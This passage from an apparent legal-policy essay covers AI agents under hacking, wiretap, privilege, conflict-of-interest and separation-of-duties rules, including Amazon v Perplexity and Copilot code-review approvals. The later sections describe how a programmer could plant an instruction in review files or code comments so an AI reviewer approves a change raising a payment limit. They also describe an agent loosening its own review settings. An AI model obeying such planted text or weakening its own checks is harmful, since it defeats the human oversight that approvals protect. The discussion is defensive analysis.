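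Perplexity's own computers might have connected to Amazon's. The judges found that they hadn't, and Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the steps:

- The browser, running on the user's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
- The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, along with the user's instructions.
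- Perplexity's servers send back directions about what to do on the page.
- The Assistant carries them out in the user's browser.

Much of this account came from a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and four other organisations. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the judges thought the account was consistent with how both companies had described their systems.

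The judges also rejected the theory that Perplexity accessed Amazon by using the Assistant as its tool. The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the Assistant is neither. In the judges' view, the user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity did not access it merely by receiving screenshots and sending directions.

The judges also worried that, under Amazon's theory, Perplexity's users might be committing a crime by helping it gain unauthorized access. They thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to expose shoppers to prosecution for using a browser. Because the Act is a criminal statute as well as a basis for lawsuits, courts are supposed to resolve real doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favour.

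Neither side's precedents settled the matter. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains that the judges read *Power Ventures* as mostly about authorisation and of little help on access. Perplexity's side cited a case about a browser extension that collected only what Meta had already sent to its users, but the judges accepted that the Assistant did more. The California claim failed along with the federal one. California defines access more broadly, but a court must still identify the person who accessed the computer or caused the access.

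The weak point in the opinion is the step from "tool" to "the user's tool". If the Assistant is a tool, somebody else must have done the accessing, but that could be Perplexity as well as the shopper, since a company can also be a "whoever". The shopper said what to buy, and Perplexity's servers worked out which buttons to press. The deciding fact seems to have been that the shopper's computer made the connection.

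### Amazon's answer

Amazon asked for a rehearing before eleven judges. Its best argument was that a user may decide very little. In the petition, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon imagined a user who says only "order paper towels", after which Perplexity's system picks Amazon, presents the user's stored password and clicks through to the checkout. Amazon argued that this user never chose to visit the store, and that "Perplexity made all the decisions and took all the actions."

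This is a good argument, and the panel's reasoning doesn't fully answer it. The opinion describes a user who directs the Assistant to find something on Amazon.com, and it's natural to say that this person went to Amazon. That is less natural if the user would have been just as happy with towels from Walmart. Still, the user asked for a purchase, handed over the password and will get the towels. People who send an assistant out for towels without naming a shop have usually authorised a visit to whichever shop the assistant picks. They may have delegated the choice, but it doesn't follow that they delegated it to Perplexity as a separate party. MLex's *Perplexity says Amazon's case over AI agent a misfit* (2026) reports that Perplexity argued earlier in the appeal that building a browser and automatically answering its users' prompts isn't the same as intentionally accessing Amazon.

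Amazon also said the panel should have deferred to Judge Chesney's findings of fact and followed *Power Ventures*. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported the petition. According to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), the group said in its brief that the ruling left "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, and that the panel had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control.

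On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit refused to change the ruling, as reported in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

### What the ruling left open

The judges decided what "access" meant under the two hacking statutes for this agent on this website, with the evidence they had, and wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in tort (the law of civil wrongs), and they didn't rule on contract claims. They wrote in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

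That footnote is less favourable to shoppers than the rest of the opinion. If the user is the one accessing Amazon, the user is also the one who breaks its terms by bringing an undisclosed agent. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against users. Unlike Perplexity, users at least have accounts they're entitled to use. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence plate database for money hadn't broken the Act, because he was allowed to use the database. But the Court left open whether limits that exist only in a contract or policy can make access unauthorised.

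Amazon has since shifted towards contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something its own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove that the judges were misinformed about which computers connect to which, the August ruling will help Perplexity much less, because the judges expressly limited it to the evidence before them.

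The evening before it filed the amended complaint, Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta. Muse's users saw a message that access by an unauthorised AI agent violated Amazon's conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed". That wording fits the Ninth Circuit's view of who is acting, since it implies that the customer agreed to the conditions and is now breaking them. But Amazon's objections were to Meta's conduct. It said that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' passwords. When Meta launched Muse, it said that the agent could use a password from secure storage without seeing it.

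### Who is listening

Suppose Mara's agent joins a phone call between her and a vendor in California, transcribes it and suggests replies. The vendor knows that it is talking to Mara, but not that the audio is also going to the supplier's servers.

Under federal law, one party's consent is usually enough to make listening in lawful. But Section 631 of California's Penal Code forbids anyone to read or learn the contents of a message in transit without the consent of all the parties, and an injured person can claim $5,000 per violation. Courts have long recognised an exception for the parties themselves. Mara can't eavesdrop on her own call, because the vendor is speaking to her, but she can be liable for helping an outsider to eavesdrop. Her liability therefore depends on whether the supplier counts as part of her side of the call or as an outsider.

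Federal judges in California have given two answers, mostly in cases about software much simpler than an AI agent. In *Graham v Noom* (2021), FullStory had supplied software that recorded what visitors typed and clicked on Noom's diet website. The judge treated FullStory as an extension of Noom because it had provided a tool for Noom to record and analyse its own data, like the maker of a tape recorder, and the plaintiffs hadn't alleged that FullStory used the data for itself. In earlier cases against Facebook, the outside company had used the data it collected to sell advertising. Because FullStory hadn't eavesdropped, Noom couldn't have helped it eavesdrop.

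*Javier v Assurance IQ* (2023) also involved recording software, this time on an insurance website, but Judge Charles Breyer rejected the *Noom* approach. He asked whether the supplier was capable of using the recordings for its own purposes, whether or not it had done so. He reasoned that the statute has a separate clause against using what an eavesdropper learns, so the clause against listening would add very little if it applied only when the listener went on to use the information. He also relied on a 1985 decision of the California Supreme Court about a woman who had asked someone to listen on an extension while she spoke to her husband. That decision distinguished repeating the conversation to someone afterwards, which she was free to do, from letting a second listener, even a machine, hear it live.

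*Ambriz v Google* (2025) applied the capability test to AI. Callers to Verizon, Hulu and other companies sued Google over a product that transcribed customer service calls and suggested answers to the human representative. The product could also speak to callers as a virtual agent. The callers said Google could use their conversations to improve its models. Google replied that its terms didn't allow this without its business customers' permission. Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case because, at that early stage, the callers only had to allege that Google had the capability, not show that it had used their calls.

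Later that year, another federal judge in California let a similar claim proceed against ConverseNow, whose AI system answered the phone for a Domino's restaurant and took a customer's order. Nobody else at the restaurant was on the line, so the system wasn't listening to somebody else's conversation in the ordinary sense. The customer thought she was talking to Domino's, and she would have been if a Domino's employee had answered. The claim could go ahead because ConverseNow allegedly used the calls to improve its own products.

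Under *Noom*, Mara's supplier is on her side of the call so long as it uses the transcript only to serve her. Under the capability test in *Javier* and *Ambriz*, it may be an outsider from the moment the sound reaches its servers. This test lets the vendor bring a claim without first finding out what goes on inside the supplier's business. But almost any company that hosts data could do something else with it, so if technical ability were enough, a firm that stored its voicemail with an outside company might be helping that company to eavesdrop. A sensible middle position would be to count a supplier as incapable if a contract forbids other uses and the supplier's engineers can't easily get at the data. *Ambriz* leaves some room for this once the court has the evidence, but a firm that wants to avoid the lawsuit would do better to ask callers for consent.

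In the Perplexity ruling, the Ninth Circuit didn't think that receiving screenshots made Perplexity the one who entered Amazon's site. But under the capability test, receiving the contents of a conversation may be what makes a supplier an eavesdropper. A supplier could therefore win under the hacking statutes and lose under the wiretap law over the same flow of data.

### Telling an agent a secret

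Mara might ask her firm's lawyer for advice about a dispute with the vendor. Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court, but the client usually loses the privilege by sharing them with an outsider. If Mara pastes the lawyer's email into her AI agent and asks for a summary, has she shared it with an outsider?

In *United States v Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan decided that a client in a similar position had. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, knew that prosecutors were investigating him for fraud. He had lawyers, but on his own initiative he used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to prepare reports on his possible defences. Some of what he typed in had come from his lawyers. FBI agents later seized about thirty of these documents in a search of his home, and he claimed privilege over them.

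Rakoff held that the reports weren't privileged. Claude isn't a lawyer, and Heppner hadn't used it at his lawyers' request. He also couldn't reasonably expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company collect what users typed, train its models on it and disclose it to others, including government authorities. Sending the reports to his lawyers afterwards didn't make them privileged. If any of the information had been privileged, he had given up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic.

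The judge suggested that the result might have been different if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude. Privilege can cover an interpreter or an accountant who helps a lawyer understand the client, and Claude might then have been in a comparable position. Whether Claude was part of the confidential relationship could therefore have depended on who had asked for its help.

A federal magistrate judge in Michigan took a different view of AI systems in *Warner v Gilbarco*, decided the same month. Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer without a lawyer and had used ChatGPT to work on her case. The employer demanded her ChatGPT records. The judge denied the request, partly because the records were protected as work product, which is material that a party prepares for a lawsuit. The employer argued that she had lost the protection by giving her material to ChatGPT, but the judge answered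 that programs like ChatGPT are "tools, not persons", even though people may be running them in the background.

The two rulings are easier to reconcile than they look. A litigant can show work product to an outsider and keep the protection, unless the disclosure makes the material likely to reach the opponent. Attorney-client privilege is much easier to lose. Warner was acting as her own lawyer, so work-product protection covered her preparation. Rakoff refused to treat Heppner's reports as work product because his lawyers hadn't asked for them and the reports didn't reflect the lawyers' strategy.

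The judges disagreed about whether to consider the company that runs the program. Rakoff considered the company and found that it had reserved the right to use and disclose what users told it. The Michigan judge thought the people running the program made no difference.

Rakoff's view is hard to square with how the law treats email. Most lawyers and clients write to each other through systems that belong to outside companies, and nobody thinks they lose privilege by doing so. Under a New York statute, a communication doesn't stop being privileged merely because the people needed to deliver it electronically may have access to it. The statute doesn't govern federal criminal cases, but it shows why hosting alone shouldn't be enough to defeat privilege. An AI supplier that reserves the right to train on the messages does more than deliver them, so there is still a fair argument for treating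 it differently. That argument is much weaker for a business account whose contract forbids training and disclosure, but Heppner's case didn't involve such an account.

### Moving the agent to another computer

Comet ran on the shopper's own machine. Many AI agents instead use a browser in the supplier's data centre, so the supplier's computer requests the page from Amazon. The first part of the Ninth Circuit's analysis would reach a different result for such an agent, even if the shopper typed the same words and received the same towels. Wilson Sonsini concludes that companies offering AI agents should avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites the agents use.

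It would be odd if so much depended on where the browser runs, because a website owner who objects to undisclosed agents has the same reasons to object either way. A 2008 copyright case that Goldman uses in his teaching is also precedent for giving location less weight. The cable company Cablevision let customers record television programmes on hard drives kept on its own premises. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. A shopper who tells a cloud-based agent to buy a particular item from Amazon has done something fairly similar. A shopper who says only "order paper towels" has given a much vaguer instruction, so the comparison is weaker.

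Goldman also mentions a case that went the other way, in which Ticketmaster won against the software supplier RMG in 2007. Ticket brokers used RMG's software to get scarce seats from Ticketmaster, and on Goldman's reading of the unclear facts, they operated it themselves. But RMG kept helping them, for example by relaying their requests through its own internet addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. Goldman thinks an AI supplier could likewise become the legally relevant actor by doing enough for its users, though nobody yet knows how much is enough. Amazon alleges that Perplexity released an update within a day to get round its barrier, and that kind of fact might count.

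Mara's firm could avoid most of these difficulties by running a model entirely on its own computers. The supplier would then receive no screenshots, calls or legal advice, so it would be hard to call the supplier an intruder, an eavesdropper or an outsider who had learned a secret. If the firm uses the supplier's servers, a contract that forbids the supplier to use the data would help the firm under *Noom* and probably with privilege, but perhaps help less under *Ambriz*. The contract would not show who had logged in to the vendor's website.

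## How conflict-of-interest rules treat two people as one

Mara's firm now needs a freight company, and she is in charge of choosing among three bidders. She owns $20,000 of shares in one of them, Calder. She asks her AI agent to rank the bids and plans to accept whatever it recommends, so that her shares won't affect the decision.

If Mara signs a contract with Calder for her firm, agency law treats her signature as the firm's. Her husband, who has never worked there, is not a party to the contract. Conflict-of-interest rules instead treat Mara as separate from the firm and often count her and her husband as one party, because she might favour a bidder that would make him richer.

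The rules don't require proof that a manager favoured a bid, because such proof would be hard to find. A bribe may show up in a bank account, but a manager who likes one bid a little more than she should leaves no trace, and may not notice her own bias. Cook (1950), a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), made this point about auditors in a speech, calling the influences on their judgment "extremely subtle and tenuous". He thought the most dangerous were those the accountant didn't recognise. Rule-makers therefore look for a relationship, which is much easier to establish, and presume the influence. This excludes some people who would have judged fairly, so the rules usually include a way to let them back in.

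### Federal officials and their families

The U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), which lawyers call section 208, makes it a crime for a federal official to take part personally and substantially in a matter in which she knows she has a financial interest. The interests of certain other people and organisations count as hers:

- her spouse, minor children and general partners
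- any organisation that she serves as an officer, director, trustee, partner or employee
- anyone with whom she is negotiating about a future job

The list is easy to apply but a little arbitrary. A child's shares stop counting when the child becomes an adult, and a brother's shares never count, even if he owns a third of the company. A separate regulation on impartiality covers some of the ties the list leaves out, but it doesn't carry the criminal penalties.

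The regulation that implements section 208, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Disqualifying financial interests*, includes an example similar to Mara's. An employee of the National Library of Medicine is asked to join a panel evaluating proposals for a new computer search system. The employee and the employee's spouse own most of the shares in a company that submitted a proposal, so the employee may not serve without a waiver. If only a competitor of their company had submitted a proposal, the employee could serve, because any effect on their shares would be indirect and speculative.

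In another example, an official at the Food and Drug Administration is married to an employee of a company that wants approval for an artificial limb. The spouse owns no shares, and neither the spouse's salary nor job depends on the approval. Section 208, the criminal statute, doesn't disqualify this official because it counts only the spouse's financial interests as the official's own. The milder impartiality regulation still applies because it covers the couple's other loyalties.

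An official with a conflict can stay out of the matter or sell the shares. She can also ask for a waiver in advance by fully disclosing the interest to the official responsible for her appointment. That official can grant the waiver only after deciding in writing that the interest isn't substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of her work.

### Lawyers in the same firm

Most American states have adopted some form of the American Bar Association's model *Rule 1.10* (2023). If a lawyer can't take a case because of a duty to another client, past or present, the other lawyers in the firm generally can't knowingly take it either. According to the official comment, which the North Dakota Courts publish, we can think of the firm as "essentially one lawyer" for purposes of loyalty, or of each lawyer as bound by the duties that the others owe.

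The second description fits the rule better, because the lawyers remain separate in some respects. If one of them owns shares in a company that a client wants to sue, the others can usually take the case unless there is a significant risk that their colleague's shares will limit their work for the client. Section 208 mainly attributes one person's shares to another. The rule for lawyers attributes duties to clients much more readily than shares, partly because colleagues may tell each other what clients have said in confidence.

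A lawyer who brings a conflict from a previous firm doesn't always disqualify the new one. The new firm can screen the lawyer by keeping them out of the case and paying them no part of the fee. It must also tell the former client in writing how the screen works and, if asked, certify that everyone has complied. But the Illinois State Bar Association's *Rule 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* lists an opinion that screening is available only when a lawyer joins a firm, so existing members can't use it to protect themselves from each other's conflicts. This seems sensible, since people who have worked together for years have had plenty of time to share information.

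According to the North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest*, the affected client can also waive the conflict by giving informed consent, confirmed in writing, but some conflicts are too severe to waive.

Government lawyers have a separate and looser rule. The influence on a government lawyer may be just as strong, but the government deals with everybody, so it would struggle to recruit lawyers if each of them brought every former client's conflicts to the whole office.

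### Auditors and work they have already done

An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of people who can't check them themselves, mainly investors. The SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants* contains the American independence rule for auditors of public companies, Rule 2-01. The SEC first considers whether a relationship or service does any of the following:

- gives the auditor and the client a mutual or conflicting interest
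- puts the auditor in the position of auditing the auditor's own work
- has the auditor acting as the client's management or employee
- makes the auditor an advocate for the client

The SEC's 2000 *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* also counts family members, covering their investments in audit clients and their jobs there. An auditor's brother, whom section 208 doesn't cover, can compromise the auditor's independence if he works in the client's accounting department. The client can't waive the rule, because it protects investors who aren't there to consent. An audit firm with good controls can get some relief if the person concerned didn't know about the problem and the firm corrects it promptly.

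The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code that professional bodies in many countries use. The code describes a self-review threat, the danger that an accountant may fail to properly judge earlier work that new work relies on, whether the accountant or a colleague at the same firm did it. The threat can exist even when nobody has money at stake, because people are bad at finding their own mistakes and may be reluctant to embarrass a colleague. Accountants must reduce the threat to an acceptable level or decline the work. If an audit client is a listed company or another public interest entity, the audit firm can't provide it with a service that might create a self-review threat to the audit.

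IESBA revised the code to address technology, effective December 2024. The revised rules cover technology that an audit firm sells or licenses to a client, as well as services that its staff perform. Suppose Mara's auditors license her firm an AI agent that matches invoices and enters them in the accounts. At the end of the year, the auditors would be checking entries made by their own product, and they could not excuse this by saying that none of them had typed the entries in.

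If the agent also approved payments, the auditors would be close to running part of their client's business. CCAB, which represents the main accountancy bodies in Britain and Ireland, specifically mentions this risk in its *Draft statement to the accountancy profession* (2026). It also gives an example of self-review in which an accountant uses, without independent oversight, an AI system they helped to design.

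Regulators are still deciding whether to change the rules further. In *Ethics is not the constraint on AI assurance. It is the foundation*, Peres Jorge (2026), a director at IESBA, noted that some were considering changes to accommodate firms that supply technology and then audit what it produces. Peres Jorge was unenthusiastic: "Technology does not neutralise independence threats. It multiplies them." In the United States, the SEC was reviewing its rules partly because companies and audit firms were adopting AI, Ho reported in *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*. The chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, denied that the aim was to relax the rules. In May, the SEC was preparing new guidance, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026).

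IESBA plans no more changes to its code for now. Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *Technology does not break the Code. But it does test it* gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target for IESBA's guidance on AI. Under CCAB's draft, accountants can already delegate tasks to an agent but remain responsible for the outcome. That makes it hard for an accountant to present the agent as a separate party, although the draft doesn't cover whether an agent could ever serve as an independent reviewer.

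### Giving the bids to the agent

These rules cover different people, but similar facts trigger them: a financial stake, the power to direct whoever is judging, shared confidential information, and earlier work on the same matter. All four are relevant to Mara's plan.

Mara owns shares in Calder, though her agent doesn't, so it matters whether she is taking part in the decision. Section 208 doesn't apply to her, because she works for a private firm, but it shows why delegating the ranking doesn't remove the conflict. Under the regulation, an official participates personally if she directly and actively supervises a subordinate's work on the matter, so an official with Mara's shares couldn't have a junior colleague rank the bids under her supervision. Mara is likewise taking part if she supervises an AI agent's ranking, whether the agent is like a junior colleague or a tool she uses to rank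 the bids herself.

Her part in the decision must also be substantial. Being head of the department isn't enough, so a finance director who owned the same shares but had nothing to do with choosing the freight company wouldn't break the rule. But a single approval at a critical step can be enough, so Mara would be taking part even if she approved the agent's recommendation without reading it.

She also wrote the agent's instructions. Suppose Calder is fast but expensive, scoring 6 out of 10 on price and 9 on speed. A rival scores 9 on price and 6 on speed. If price counts for 60% of the total and speed for 40%, the rival wins by 7.8 to 7.2. If Mara reverses the weights, Calder wins by the same margin. In both cases, the agent does the sums correctly and treats every bidder alike.

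Mara might have good reasons to care about speed. Perhaps the firm lost several customers last year because of late deliveries. CCAB's draft tells accountants not to enter prompts designed to produce biased outcomes. That would cover a manager who chose the weights to help Calder, but not obviously one who sincerely came to believe that speed was important after buying shares in a fast company. With a rule against conflicts, no one has to tell these two managers apart.

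It would be much less worrying if a colleague free of pressure from Mara had set the weights before any bids arrived and she couldn't change them. CCAB counts pressure to use particular prompts as an intimidation threat, so a boss who never touches the agent can still compromise its work.

Mara could also influence the result by choosing among the agent's answers, which can vary from one run to the next. Suppose Calder comes first in 30% of runs, and the runs are independent. If Mara runs the agent five times, Calder has an 83% chance of coming first at least once. She could put that ranking in the file and delete the others.

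She might do something similar without meaning to cheat. If the agent ranked Calder last, she might suspect that it had misread the bid and rerun the agent, but she would be less likely to check if it ranked Calder first. Her power to reject a ranking therefore matters even if she never openly overrules one.

The way CCAB says it drafted its own statement is a harmless example of choosing among outputs. It gave instructions to several AI tools, sometimes repeating the same prompts, and combined parts of the results into a draft that its ethics group then refined. CCAB accepts full responsibility for the statement, which seems right because its members chose what to keep.

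Confidential information is easier to deal with. Mara's agent can probably search her mailbox, which might contain a message from a friend at Calder about the lowest price it would accept. To screen a human colleague from that message, a firm would have to trust people not to mention it. With software, the firm can start a new copy of the agent with an empty memory, block its access to Mara's files, and check the logs afterwards. In terms of the Illinois distinction between new and existing lawyers, an agent that has worked from Mara's mailbox for a year is like an existing colleague, and the new copy is more like a recruit who has never met her.

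The screen still has to be in place before the agent starts work. The American Bar Association warned in a 2024 ethics opinion that a law firm's own AI tools might reveal one client's information to lawyers whom the firm had screened from it. An agent that searches every file it can open could breach the screen even if everyone at the firm respected it.

As for earlier work, suppose Mara and her agent wrote a report last year recommending Calder for a trial contract. If the agent finds the report while ranking the new bids, it may treat their old opinion as evidence. Mara would have a self-review problem even if she sold her shares, and starting a new copy of the agent wouldn't remove it so long as she was still in charge. (Models can also favour their own writing, which could matter if the agent had written the report.)

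### An agent with no stake of its own

Mara could object that the agent is fairer than anyone else at the firm because it has no savings, relatives or career to protect. A colleague without shares in Calder might still have gone to school with its sales director. The firm could also remove the bidders' names before the agent saw the bids, and might well get a better ranking than it would from a committee.

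This is a good reason for the firm to use an agent, but not for Mara to run it. If the agent is as impartial as she says, the firm loses very little by asking a colleague to run it instead.

An agent can be biased even if it has no personal stake. Riedl and Desai's shopping agent had nothing to gain from the more expensive seller, but the company behind the agent did. They treat this problem as separate from an agent misunderstanding its user or exceeding its instructions. An agent could understand Mara perfectly and still favour Calder because the agent's supplier had a deal with Calder. Section 208's list doesn't include the supplier of an official's software, so the firm would have to ask about such deals itself, as it might ask a consultant.

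The agent could also pick up Mara's preferences without being told. Developers train models partly on what users like, and models tend to agree with the people they work for. If her emails are full of praise for Calder, the agent may favor Calder's bid, as a junior employee might after learning that the boss wants it to win.

A better objection is that the firm no longer needs to presume influence if it can test for it. The firm can save every instruction and answer. It can also swap the bidders' names and see whether the agent's ranking changes, which it could hardly do with a committee that had already read the bids. For biases in the agent itself, these tests are probably more useful than any rule about relationships.

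Swapping the companies' names and checking the log are less useful for finding out whether Mara's shares influenced her. The swap wouldn't reveal anything wrong with her weights, because the agent would still choose whichever company was fast and expensive. The log would record that she gave speed a weight of 60%, but not why. So the original reason for presuming influence still applies to the person giving the instructions.

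The firm can solve the problem fairly easily. Mara can disclose her shares and leave the choice to a colleague, who should set the weights before opening the bids and keep every ranking the agent produces. Alternatively, she can sell the shares, or the firm can decide in writing that they are too small to matter.

If Mara steps aside, she should make sure her agent does too. The federal regulation describes a senior official whose land would rise in value if the government enlarged a national park, and suggests that the official tell subordinates in writing not to raise the subject. Mara's agent may be answering routine emails for her. Unless somebody tells it to leave the freight contract alone, it could answer a colleague's question about the bids and bring her back into the decision without her knowing.

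## Separation of duties and whose approval counts

If Mara owns no shares in a vendor, the conflict rules don't stop her from paying it. Her firm still wants a second person to approve any payment above $10,000, because even a manager with no reason to favour anyone can mistype an amount, believe a forged invoice or steal. Accountants call this separation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no one person can both carry it out and approve it.

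Suppose one in 50 of the payments Mara prepares is wrong, and her colleague Ines, who approves payments, misses a tenth of the errors. Then about one payment in 500 goes out wrong, or more if Ines tends to miss the same errors as Mara. Separate approval also makes theft harder, because Mara would need Ines to be careless or to join in, and asking a colleague to join in a theft is risky.

An AI agent can let one person both request and approve the same action without the records showing it. If Mara's agent has its own account, the payment system records two names whether she approves the agent's payment or the agent approves hers.

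The problem is older than language-model agents. GitHub is a website where programmers store code and review each other's changes. A programmer proposes a change in a pull request, and once enough reviewers have approved it, someone merges it into the main version. In January 2022, GitHub added a setting to stop its automation tool, Actions, from supplying a required approval, because a user could otherwise merge a change that no other user had reviewed (GitHub, 2022). GitHub still allowed these approvals by default to avoid disrupting existing projects.

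Programmers have since worked out more detailed rules for AI approvals than accountants have, and the programmers' rules can directly affect payments. Suppose Owen, a programmer at Mara's firm, wants to edit the line of code that sets the $10,000 limit. If he raises the limit to $100,000, Mara's $48,000 payment no longer needs a second approver.

### Two trusted persons

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of standards for protecting software from tampering. In version 1.2, the part on changes to code, called *Source*, has four levels. The first three require an organisation to track versions of its code, keep a reliable history of who changed what, and enforce its own rules with technical controls. Level 4 adds review by two people, so that no one person can subvert the organisation's intent.

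At Level 4, two "trusted persons" must agree to a change before it enters a protected branch, such as the version of the code that the firm releases. A trusted person must be a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. The two can be the uploader and a separate reviewer, or two different reviewers.

If Owen has an AI model write a change and uploads it under his own name, he is the uploader, and his colleague Lena can be the reviewer. If an AI agent uploads the change, the uploader isn't human, so both Owen and Lena have to review it. The same two people are responsible in either case. SLSA counts only the humans, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether Owen and the agent are one party.

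Counting humans doesn't ensure that they understand the code, so Owen could upload a change he has never read. Some of SLSA's other requirements help, because the system must show reviewers clearly what a change would do, and they must approve the final version. If an agent keeps editing after Lena approves, somebody has to review the new edits.

### The trusted robot

SLSA lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from a rule, for example by allowing it to merge changes without review by two people. Its examples are Dependabot, which proposes updates to the outside code that a project uses, and programs that move code from one project to another. The organisation must authorise the robot to act in explicitly defined contexts, and the robot's "identity and codebase cannot be unilaterally influenced".

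That last condition is a useful test of whether a program is separate from the person whose work it handles. If Owen could log in as the robot, its approval might be his own, and if he could rewrite its code, he could make it approve whatever he liked. The condition allows changes to the robot as long as no one can make them alone.

This works well for a conventional program, whose code largely determines what it does. An AI agent's behaviour can change with every instruction while its code stays the same. Owen might be unable to edit the agent's code but still able to tell it, in plain English, that payment limits don't matter. The condition would have to cover the agent's standing instructions, its memory, the tools it consults and the choice of model, as well as its code, to serve the same purpose.

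Even then, Owen would have some influence, because a reviewer has to read the change he wrote. He influences Lena in the same way when she finds his explanation convincing. But if Owen left a comment in the code telling reviewers to approve it, Lena wouldn't think she had to obey. A language model, however, receives its instructions and the code as one stream of text, so it may follow the comment as if it were an instruction.

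The supplier can influence the reviewer as well. GitHub's Copilot code review, an AI tool that comments on pull requests, uses models that GitHub picks and customers can't switch. This prevents Owen from choosing a more lenient model, but GitHub can change the model without asking the firm. The reviewer is therefore separate from Owen but not from GitHub. That may not matter to a firm mainly worried about its own staff, though the firm has more reason to care if GitHub's software also wrote the change.

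A robot that passed this test still wouldn't be a trusted person under SLSA. The exception is for the robot's own contributions, such as Dependabot's updates, and using the exception to let a robot give the second approval for Owen's work would go far beyond that purpose.

### How GitHub counts approvals

Another part of Copilot, the cloud agent, takes a coding task from a programmer and opens a pull request with the finished change. While the agent was in preview, people who had assigned it a task couldn't approve the result in projects that required approvals, according to GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*. The person who asked for the change may now approve it, but the approval doesn't count towards the required number. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* confirms that another reviewer has to approve it.

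So GitHub treats Owen much like the author, even if Copilot wrote every line. It can do this because it lists Copilot as the author of the changes it makes and the programmer who asked for them as the co-author.

The rule stops a dishonest programmer from asking Copilot for exactly the change he wants to slip through and then posing as its reviewer. An honest programmer only has to ask a colleague for a review. Owen might object that he is the best reviewer available, since he didn't write the code, comes to it fresh, and knows better than Lena what it is supposed to do. That is a reason for him to read it, and GitHub encourages him to, but his approval still doesn't count.

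At first, GitHub kept Copilot from approving changes too. The cloud agent couldn't approve or merge a pull request, and a human had to review its work. Copilot code review left comments, but they didn't count as approvals.

On 1 September 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* announced that administrators could let Copilot's approval count towards the required number. The setting is off by default, and there are three levels of control:

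- An enterprise can keep approvals off everywhere or let each of its organisations decide.
- An organisation can turn them on or off for all its repositories (a repository holds one project's code), turn them on for particular ones, or leave the choice to each repository's administrators.
- A repository's administrators can also choose which files Copilot may approve.

If someone changes the code after Copilot approves it, GitHub cancels the approval, as it would a human reviewer's.

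GitHub describes Copilot's approval as satisfying the rule "the same way a teammate's approval would". But the same guide tells customers to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review, and GitHub's *Application card* warns that Copilot may miss problems, especially in large or complex changes. A project that requires two approvals can follow the advice on human review with one from Copilot and one from Lena, but in a project that requires only one, Copilot's may be the only approval a change gets.

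### Instructions from the branch under review

A project can include files that tell Copilot how to review its code, for example by setting out the team's coding standards or identifying the parts that need the closest scrutiny. When Copilot reviews a pull request, it reads these files from the branch that contains the proposed change, not the branch the change would merge into. GitHub says this lets programmers test new instructions before merging them.

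It also lets Owen raise the payment limit and, in the same pull request, add an instruction that payment limits are business decisions which reviewers shouldn't question. Copilot would read this instruction while deciding whether to approve his change. If Owen gave Lena the code with new guidelines for reviewing it, she would probably ask why.

Read narrowly, SLSA's condition for a trusted robot doesn't rule this out, because Owen hasn't touched Copilot's identity or the software that GitHub runs. But he has changed, on his own, the instructions Copilot will use to judge his work. If the condition is meant to stop people from controlling their own reviewers, Copilot fails it. Copilot might well ignore a crude instruction from Owen, but the firm would be relying on it to do so.

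An administrator can close most of this gap by choosing which files Copilot may approve. If the instruction files aren't among them, a person has to approve Owen's new guideline. The administrator would need to be thorough, since Copilot takes instructions from several places, including AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and REVIEW.md. The administrator should also prevent Copilot from approving changes to the code that sets payment limits.

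So should the files that list the outside code a project uses. GitHub excludes these files from Copilot's review. If Owen's change also added a malicious package to one of them, Copilot could approve the change without having checked the package.

Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a competing product that handles part of this differently, using a check that reads its policy from the default branch, normally the main version of the code. The policy can set how many people must approve a change to each part of the code, and where Claude may approve. If several rules apply, the check uses the strictest. Owen could propose a looser policy, but the old one would govern the pull request that proposed it. This protects the rule about who must approve, though Claude still has to read whatever Owen has written in the change.

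The firm also has to protect its review settings. In November, GitHub announced that customers could manage Copilot's settings for code review through APIs, which let one program operate another (*Copilot code review*, 2026). This will save time for a company with hundreds of repositories, but an agent working with an administrator's credentials might then be able to loosen the rules for reviewing its own work.

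### Copilot approving Copilot

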